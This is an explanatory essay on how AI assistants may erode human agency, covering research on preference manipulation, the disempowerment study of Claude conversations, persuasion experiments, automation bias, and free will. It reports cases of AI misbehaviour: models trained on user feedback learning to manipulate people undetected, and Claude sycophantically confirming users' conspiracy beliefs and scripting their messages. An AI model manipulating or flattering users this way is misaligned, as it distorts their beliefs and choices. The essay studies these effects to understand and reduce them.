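Suppose a retired man asks an AI assistant every Friday how to spend his Saturday. He likes gardening, fishing, singing in a choir and going to the cinema. The assistant suggests whatever it expects him to enjoy most, and he takes the advice and has a good day. Two years later he spends every Saturday gardening. The assistant has never disobeyed or deceived him, and he would say that gardening is what he wants to do. He may have found out what he likes best, or he may like gardening best because the assistant kept suggesting it, so that he became good at it while his fishing friends stopped calling.

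In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that AI can reduce people's agency even if it does exactly what they intend, because it also shapes what they intend. Their argument is conceptual and predates today's assistants. It mainly concerns future systems that are far more capable than people.

The argument starts from how AI safety researchers define alignment. Evan Hubinger, for example, counts an AI as aligned in its effects if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad or dangerous. This definition treats people's judgment as fixed, but their upbringing, their friends and the technology they use all shape their intentions, and an assistant they consult every day does too. If the assistant changes their standards, they may approve of actions they would once have rejected, and it will still count as aligned under this definition.

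Mitelut and colleagues explain why people might end up with fewer aims, rather than just different ones. An AI serving someone with many aims has to make trade-offs between them, and some are easier to satisfy than others, so they expect the AI to favour the easy ones until the rest disappear. This could happen even if the AI doesn't seek power, and people might not notice it. They think evolution gave people a feeling of control that was a good enough guide to real control for most of history, but AI could remove the control and leave the feeling. They also think people lose agency as AI gets better at predicting them, which is a separate argument about free will.

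When one of the authors posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that wanting good options is itself a human value, so an AI that had learned human values would protect people's options anyway. The author replied that agency needs priority because otherwise truth and other things people value will come under destructive pressure, and that people's values are flexible, with no firm biological limit on how far they can be worn away. The objection holds if the AI sticks to what people valued at the start, but not if it keeps learning from people who are losing interest in having options, such as the retired man, who won't ask anyone to keep a place for him in the choir.

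### A formula for protecting agency

Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI to calculate its effect on agency separately from whether people approve of what it does. They treat agency as the ability to choose goals that serve one's well-being, with the means to achieve them and without domination by others. Their formula works as follows:

1. List the goals a person could pursue, g₁, g₂ and so on.
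2. Give each goal a value, f(g), for how much it contributes to her agency. Her total freedom, F, is the sum of these values.
3. For each action the AI could take, predict what the values would be afterwards. A goal that keeps or increases its value counts in full. The AI multiplies the new value of a goal that has declined by a weight, ζ (the Greek letter zeta).
4. Add up the results for everyone the action affects, add how far people would approve of the action, and choose the action with the best total.

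The published formula selects the action with the lowest total, but the surrounding text describes maximising rewards and penalising losses, so the formula must have been meant to select the highest.

The weight ζ fails to penalise the total loss of a goal, as an example that isn't in the paper shows. If approval is ignored, a person with two goals worth 5 each has a total of 10. An action that raises the first goal to 11 and destroys the second scores 11 + ζ × 0, which is 11 for any finite value of ζ. The AI would therefore prefer this action to leaving her alone. The paper allows ζ to be minus infinity if no loss at all is acceptable, but infinity times zero has no definite value, so even this doesn't clearly rule the action out.

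If the weight is negative, an AI following the formula would destroy a goal rather than slightly damage it. Suppose the weight ζ is −1 and the first goal stays at 5. Reducing the second goal from 5 to 4 gives a score of 5 − 4 = 1, reducing it to 1 gives a score of 4, and destroying it gives a score of 5.

The formula can be fixed by penalising the decrease itself instead of multiplying whatever is left. The action in the first example then scores 11 − 5ζ, which is worse than 10 when ζ is greater than 0.2. The AI would accept a loss only if the gains elsewhere were more than 1 + ζ times as large. The mistake in the formula therefore doesn't refute the idea behind it.

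Choosing ζ is still difficult. If it is infinite in the corrected version, the AI isn't allowed to do anything that reduces the value of any goal. But people often close off options for good reasons. Someone who trains as a surgeon usually gives up the chance to be a concert pianist, and an assistant forbidden to cause any loss couldn't help her apply to medical school. If ζ is finite, a large enough gain will outweigh any loss, and the gain may come from approval, because the formula adds approval and agency together. The two therefore compete, although Mitelut and colleagues describe them as separate objectives that don't. This is a serious problem for their purposes because they think AI can manipulate approval.

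They acknowledge that calculating agency is difficult and that even describing it is an unsolved problem. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024), is more cautious and proposes only that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

### Four actions and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions. The actions had different chances of paying off, but all four were worth the same in the long run. The actions' values drifted at random over 10,000 steps. The AI worked out which action was best at the time, suggested it and slightly raised its value. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but one action gradually crowded out the other three. The simulated person also collected much more reward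 than without the AI, so the AI would have looked successful in a satisfaction survey.

Such a small nudge could matter because it adds up over many steps, while random changes largely cancel out. Suppose an action's value moves up or down by one unit at random at each step, and the AI always adds 1/200 of a unit. After 10,000 steps, the random movements alone will usually leave the value within about 100 units of where it started. The nudges will have added 50 units, about half the size of that drift.

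The crowding out follows from feedback built into the simulation. The AI raises the value of whichever action is already ahead, which makes that action more likely to be ahead next time, so it is unsurprising that a single action wins. The simulation shows that a weak influence can have a large effect if this feedback exists. It can't show that the feedback exists between real people and their assistants, and the paper calls its own simulations relatively trivial. People also get bored, which works against the feedback, since a fiftieth Saturday in the garden may be less appealing than the fifth. A rising value in the simulation could also mean either that a person has come to like an action more or that the action now brings better results. Similarly, fishing could lose value for the retired man because he has lost interest in it or because he has lost his fishing friends.

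The paper discusses two remedies. One is to fix the AI's view of the person's values at the start, which other researchers had proposed for recommendation systems that polarise their users. The AI then no longer updates its view to match the changes it causes, but it can still push people towards whatever it favoured at first. This is at best a partial remedy, and the LessWrong summary reports results similar to those without it. The other remedy is a hard limit on how far the AI may influence people's values. A low enough limit would stop the crowding out in a simulation, where the programmer knows the exact size of every nudge. With a real assistant, someone would first have to measure how much of the change in a person's values the assistant had caused.

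### Which of a person's wishes an assistant should serve

Fixing an AI's view of someone's values also fails for a more general reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her earlier wishes, it has to refuse. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health so that she could eat fast food with a clear conscience. She would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

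Developers usually train AI as if a person had a single, unchanging reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the AI's actions can change the reward function itself. Their simplest case is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he scores this at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores being shown more at +100 each time. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. So the AI does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have refused if asked.

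Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would try to keep him one, and would draw him back if he changed his mind. A therapy chatbot could likewise keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed in his first session. Following someone's original preferences can even lead an AI to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served only the original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

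Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. One uses the preferences a person has at the end, which lets the AI influence people in any way as long as they end up approving. The researchers think the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles this rule. Another rule makes the AI look only one step ahead. That rules out slow manipulation but permits clickbait, which attracts people at once and loses their trust later. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person that could result would rate the AI's overall behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either allows undesirable influence or forbids too much.

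The examples are very simple and assume that the AI knows people's preferences and how they change, but they are enough to show that each rule can fail. They also support a weaker version of Mitelut and colleagues' claim that AI aligned only with people's intentions is *guaranteed* to reduce their agency. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the result depends on which preferences the AI serves and how far ahead it looks. For simple cases with one possible and permanent change of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI adding up the scores a person gives at each moment will do best by causing the change, provided that it looks far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher scores on average. Not every change meets that condition. An AI can also change preferences in ways that widen a person's interests, for example by introducing the retired man to chess.

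Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their results, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without deciding which of a friend's changing wishes should count. That is a fair point, but a friend usually influences only a few people and doesn't become better at gaining their approval with every conversation.

### Limiting influence or protecting options

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea of a hard limit into a formula. They think AI can't avoid influencing people's preferences and that trying to prevent this would be a mistake, so they propose limiting how much influence it has. At each moment, the formula compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI to those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an AI tutor, a human tutor. The difference must never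 exceed a set maximum, and the differences over the whole period must not add up to more than a fixed total.

This would restrict many kinds of manipulation, but it could miss the narrowing that worries Mitelut and colleagues, because the formula compares averages. Suppose that without an assistant the retired man would divide his time evenly between gardening and fishing, and that the assistant is equally likely to make him obsessed with one or the other. His life becomes narrower either way, but the average of the two outcomes is still an even division, so the formula measures no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would avoid this problem because it compares the whole range of ways a person's preferences might develop.

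The budget has the opposite fault, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. If an assistant got someone interested in chess, her new hobby would use up more of the budget every week she kept playing. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits for later research. They also point out that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is inadequate where their existing preferences are part of the harm, as in addiction. So the proposal clarifies what a limit on influence would involve, but nobody could apply it to an assistant yet.

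An alternative is to protect people's options and leave their preferences alone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on people's power to bring about whatever conditions they might want, combined fairly across people and over time. This objective comes close to what Mitelut and colleagues asked for, and it removes much of the AI's incentive to change what people want, since making their wishes easier to satisfy doesn't improve its score.

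However, the retired man can still go fishing whenever he likes, and the simulated person can still choose any of the four actions. A measure of their power would probably show little loss, because the change is in what they are inclined to do. In Prunkl's terms, their agency is largely intact but their authenticity is in doubt. Protecting options is a good defence against assistants that make people dependent or close off alternatives, but some limit on how much assistants influence people would still be necessary.

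### Signs of the feedback in real use

In later experiments with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained to get positive feedback can learn to manipulate people to get it, and that standard tests may not reveal this. The result confirms part of Mitelut and colleagues' argument, that training on approval can reward a model for influencing people, but a manipulative model isn't the obedient assistant they describe.

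*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even when they hadn't chosen the AI in the first place. If that preference leads them to use AI more, the result is a feedback loop. But the participants made their choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. The researchers therefore ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI, randomly assigning people to talk to an AI about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Even a lasting preference for AI wouldn't show that people's choices had narrowed, because someone who gains an AI confidant and keeps her friends has one more option than before.

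Feedback can also run through a whole population. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and companies then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when nobody accounts for this feedback. A user tells an assistant her opinion, the assistant learns it and later repeats it, and she takes the repetition as independent confirmation, in effect counting her own opinion twice.

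In one model, a single AI advises N − 1 people. It gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of something false and stays that way. Otherwise it eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the product passes 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. That sounds low, but people tend to give less weight to a large group's opinion than to a friend's, and both people and AI can check facts for themselves.

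Qiu and colleagues also found that, in real conversations with GPT models, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, and it fits the idea of a feedback loop. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things. What people type to an assistant is also an imperfect guide to what they want from life, and a new model may attract new uses.

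A realistic test of Mitelut and colleagues' argument would have to follow people for months. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals shift over such periods anyway, as their personalities and circumstances change, but that most evaluations of language models assume fixed preferences. Researchers could compare what people wanted at the start with what they endorse after long use of an assistant, but *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) warns that an ordinary change of mind can look much like one the interaction produced. Researchers would therefore need to randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without one.

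To test the feedback itself, they would also need two versions of the assistant, one that adapts its suggestions to each person's recent choices and one that doesn't. They would have to record the options people considered as well as the ones they chose, then withdraw the assistant for a while to see whether old interests came back. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes measures of whether AI preserves its users' agency, lists control over decisions separately from relationships with other people. A single score wouldn't be enough, because the retired man might do well on control and badly on relationships. If Mitelut and colleagues are right, people with the adaptive assistant should consider fewer and fewer options compared with the other groups, even if they are just as satisfied.

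## How AI assistants influence beliefs, judgments and actions

An assistant can change what someone thinks or does in a single conversation. Suppose a woman whose relationship is going badly asks whether her partner is manipulating her. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Sharma and colleagues' short account of their study of Claude, uses a similar case. The assistant could repeat all three failures from the forest case by wrongly confirming her suspicion, deciding for her what matters most, and writing an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

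The study estimated how often real conversations carried a risk of such failures. But observing conversations alone can't show what people would have thought or done without an assistant. Experiments on persuasion and on how readily people accept AI answers can test this, though in more artificial settings.

### How the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only the results. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical requests. It also removed those where the user meant harm, since an assistant shouldn't empower someone to hurt others. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

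A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. Each scale ran from none to severe:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant flatters the user or lets small errors pass | It supports doubtful beliefs or gives one-sided information | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgments | The user sometimes asks what it thinks is right | The user regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | The user hands over moral judgment altogether |
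| Actions | The user asks for direction on small decisions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in many parts of life |

The rating for beliefs depends mainly on what the assistant does, while the ratings for judgments and actions depend largely on how much the user hands over. Someone who delegates most of her decisions could therefore get a severe rating for actions even if all the advice was good. Opus's ratings also had to take into account the stakes and whether the user pushed back, and to exclude role-play that the user knew was role-play. Telling someone who is often distracted and forgetful that he could very well have ADHD might count as moderate, because the stakes of a medical diagnosis are high.

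Opus rated four further conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. None of these is a harm in itself. Patients, for example, reasonably treat doctors as authorities. Finally, Opus wrote descriptions of the conversations, and software grouped similar ones so that a model could summarise each group.

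To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though a single level separates moderate from severe. In a separate test, the small model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

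### What the conversations contained

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

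The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. In software development, which made up roughly 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

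When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already suspected, or by claiming to know things that nobody could know, such as what an absent person was thinking. It rarely did so by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users described surveillance and plots against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". They took each reply as proof and came back describing a larger plot. For value judgments, users typically asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude gave a verdict. For actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script. Some users asked what to say at every step of a romance, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

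A high rating for disempowerment potential doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient whose doctor controls her treatment and much of what she knows about her illness. The doctor could disempower her, but a good doctor doesn't. The woman with the difficult partner might likewise receive a script, realise that it matches exactly what she means, and be glad of the help.

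Opus looked for signs of actual harm within each conversation, such as a user saying she had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. It found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and most of them still believed the theories. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". Opus found no actual distortion of value judgments, but someone who has absorbed another's values is unlikely to report it.

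Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high, since the researchers had only a handful of known cases to test this step on.

The same doubt applies to the main result, the rate of 0.076%. A reader of the short account suggested that false alarms might outnumber real cases at such a low rate. The rate amounts to about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus mistakenly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, its mistakes alone could account for nearly the whole figure. A check of 50 conversations, which deliberately overrepresented suspected severe cases, can't rule that out. The evidence that serious cases exist is much stronger than the evidence for their exact number. The rate is therefore a rough indication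 of scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as precise.

### Why people like being agreed with

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because companies ask people which answers they prefer and train models to give more like them, and people often prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and others in which talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. An assistant that always took a user's side might therefore please her but make things harder with her partner.

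Ratings from Claude's users fit this account. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. People may enjoy having their suspicions confirmed, or they may want someone else to decide. They also rate a conversation before they know how the advice will turn out.

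Conversations with signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted also had above-average ratings, which suggests that the users hadn't noticed anything wrong. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, but this was almost inevitable because Opus identified many of those cases by the users' expressions of regret. The ratings also don't show that users preferred the distorting answers to better ones, because they weren't offered a choice between the two.

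Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. Developers train assistants using these models, which predict the answers people will favour. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't strongly encourage such answers, as raw ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them much either. Developers who want assistants to protect users' judgment will probably have to train them specifically to do so.

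### Whether the problem is growing

Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. But the increase continued over several months, which new models alone wouldn't explain. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

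The trend is real for conversations that people chose to rate, but those may not represent ordinary use, and the data don't establish that Claude became more harmful. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may complain about broken code, which would leave a larger share of ratings on personal conversations. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again towards the end of the year.

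Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, including the one who carried out the analysis, and Claude models rated Claude conversations. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be higher or lower. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), an outside group at Stanford later studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It found that people directed the work in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But more than half of the conversations involved delegating tasks with serious consequences. The Stanford group was free to publish unwelcome results, but it too saw only the categories Claude had sorted the conversations into, and Anthropic admits that sorting errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

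Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Opus saw each conversation on its own, so it couldn't tell whether a user later reconsidered, and it had to guess her values from what she typed. There is also no comparison with other advisers. Friends often agree too quickly that someone's partner is awful, and some professionals confidently give bad advice. The reader who worried about false alarms also thought that anyone who advised 10,000 people and talked fewer than ten of them out of their own judgment would have a good record. Without figures for friends, therapists and fortune tellers, nobody can tell whether confiding in Claude leaves people's judgment more distorted than it would otherwise have been.

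### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

Researchers can measure an assistant's influence more directly by randomly deciding who talks to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

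The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points towards the model's side, and by about 15 points among people who had disagreed at first. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which is still considerable for a nine-minute conversation.

In these experiments, giving models information about the participant made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. The way developers refined a model afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also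 trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most. With its help, a small free model became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a similarly persuasive system.

The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

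Models that supplied more facts also got more of them wrong, apparently because they ran out of good evidence. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. Conversations of that kind contained about 22 checkable claims, six or seven of them inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself didn't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing.

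These results show what someone could do with an assistant built to persuade, but most assistants aren't built for that. The participants were paid, and few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about housing policy. Moving a slider is also easier than changing a vote. On the other hand, the newest models in the experiments date from early 2025, and an assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Sharma and colleagues mention an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote with help from a model that favoured one opinion, and the opinions in their texts shifted. The woman who asks for help with a message to her partner could be influenced in this way without discussing her views of him.

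### Accepting answers without checking them

People sometimes accept an automated system's output even when they could have seen that it was wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias and studied it long before chatbots existed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person delegates one step but still directs how the problem is solved.

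Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

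In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of its influence than the 80% figure. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), and those who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident than the rest.

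The pattern persisted in the second experiment, which had a 30-second limit on each puzzle, and in the third, which added payment and immediate feedback. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave accept that following an AI can be sensible, and their results support this. People who had the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people managed alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would help far more. But people were worryingly bad at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, although the puzzles contained everything they needed to check them.

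Sometimes the best answer is "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the AI model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask it declined 6% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

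In a later experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 30 out of 100. People with AI answered only 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 76. The researchers then offered ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, reminding participants before every question. People with AI consulted it less and declined to answer more often, but they still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen unprompted, as it now does in many search engines.

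Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what people had reason to expect. Most people know AI as a good source of facts, and some better models answered most of the same questions correctly, so people may not have been foolish to ask. Still, in the experiments, having an answer available almost stopped people from admitting ignorance, and small payments changed this only a little. Someone deciding whether to leave her partner has far more at stake than ten cents and might think harder, but she would find it harder to discover that the advice was wrong.

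The way assistants write probably adds to their influence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent language gives people the impression of a mind that understands, even when they know they are talking to a machine, and that they may treat it as a friend or a trusted expert. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and others in which participants' confidence in their own judgments rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it. People might therefore keep more of their own doubts if assistants admitted uncertainty.

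### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Changing someone's mind doesn't in itself reduce her autonomy. A friend who points out that the woman's partner has apologised and kept his promises since gives her a reason she can check against what she remembers. She may decide that the change in him is enough or that it comes too late. This kind of persuasion respects her autonomy because it works through her own judgment, and it may leave her better able to act on her values. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses, for example by flattering her, frightening her or controlling what she knows.

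Colburn's test for the fox and the grapes is whether someone would keep a preference after learning what caused it. Suppose someone tells the woman that the assistant agreed with her because its training had rewarded agreement. If she believed the assistant only because it sounded sure, her belief should not survive. If it had pointed out things her partner did, she could still weigh them for herself. The test misses some manipulation, since a relative can openly make someone feel guilty until she gives in, and most people would call that manipulative. But it works well for sycophancy, which depends on the user not noticing it.

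Persuasion can be disrespectful even when it offers facts. A liar also appeals to his listener's judgment, but he gives her false information, so her careful reasoning serves his purposes. The persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were somewhere between an honest friend and a liar. They gave reasons, and most of their claims were true. But the researchers' method picked replies by how much they were likely to change opinions, regardless of accuracy, and nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. A barrister also chooses arguments because they work, but the jury knows whom she represents and hears from the other side. An assistant that argues for a position should at least make clear that it is doing so and on whose behalf, give claims that are accurate and not misleadingly selected, and leave the person time to check them.

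It is less clear whether an assistant can manipulate someone if nobody intends it to. Sycophancy may come from training on ratings, without any plan to deceive. One could reasonably say that manipulation requires intent, and that such an assistant is only a bad adviser. But a company that knows its training rewards flattery and continues anyway is responsible for the result. The label matters less to the user, because an honest mistake can distort her beliefs as much as a lie.

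People who copy a chatbot's answer to a puzzle have usually not been manipulated in the ordinary sense, because they were free to work it out themselves. The experiments by Shaw and Nave are an exception only because the researchers set up the chatbot to mislead. More accurate assistants would make this habit less harmful for questions of fact, where relying on a good source is a normal way to learn. Greater accuracy would help much less when someone asks whether to forgive her partner, because the answer depends partly on what she cares about. Even wise, well-informed advice could be wrong for her, and she can find that out only by using her own judgment.

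## Whether prediction and influence by AI threaten free will

A woman who asks an AI assistant whether to leave her partner may get poor advice and still make up her own mind. But some writers fear that if an AI could predict her decision, or shape it without her noticing, the decision may never have been up to her. Whether that follows depends on what free will requires, and philosophers have given three main answers.

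Many say that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, so that a person leaves freely only if she could also have stayed. List (2025) defends a version of this view in *Can AI systems have free will?* He holds that a person has free will if she acts on beliefs and desires, can take more than one course of action, and controls what she does, meaning that her intentions make the difference to how she acts.

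Others say she has to be the source of her decision, whether or not she had alternatives. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that Luther still acted freely, because he was the author of his refusal. List replies that Luther could have backed down, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

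On the remaining account, a decision is free if the process behind it responds to reasons. Suppose the woman decides to stay, but would have left if she had learned that her partner was stealing from her. Her thinking responds to reasons, whereas someone acting on a compulsion might do the same thing whatever she learned. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this account.

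An older disagreement about determinism underlies these. Determinism is the idea that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers agreed. If determinism does rule out free will, people in a deterministic world never had any, and an AI that predicted their choices would reveal this rather than cause it.

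### What brain scans can predict

The best-known evidence that choices are predictable comes from neuroscience. In experiments that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983, people watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, which began at least about 300 milliseconds before the reported moment. Many people concluded that the brain starts an action before the person consciously decides on it.

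A third of a second is hard to measure reliably when people have to watch a moving light and their own thoughts at once. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) describes three studies that looked at brain activity longer before a decision, using fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In the first, participants pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and reported which letter had been on a screen when they decided. The analysis covered 12 people. Software used patterns of activity in two brain regions to predict which button they would press, and was right about 60% of the time. It could do this several seconds before they were aware of having decided. A later study, in which people chose between adding and subtracting, had similar results.

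Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the scans improved predictions only a little. Soon and his colleagues also deliberately gave people no reason to prefer either option, and they selected participants who tended to choose both about equally often. Someone deciding whether to end a relationship has plenty of reasons, and we can learn little about how she weighs them from a study of arbitrary button presses. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers warned that they hadn't ruled out free will and didn't know whether people could still reverse a decision that the brain had prepared.

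*The performance of mind* points out a further weakness in Libet's result. Before the readiness potential began, his participants had already consciously decided to move, since they had agreed to do the experiment. At most, they became aware late of exactly when they would move.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation of the readiness potential. They suggest that activity in the brain's movement system constantly drifts up and down at random, and that when people have no reason to choose one moment over another, they move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Since every recording ends with a crossing, the average rises towards the end even if nothing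 was preparing the movement.

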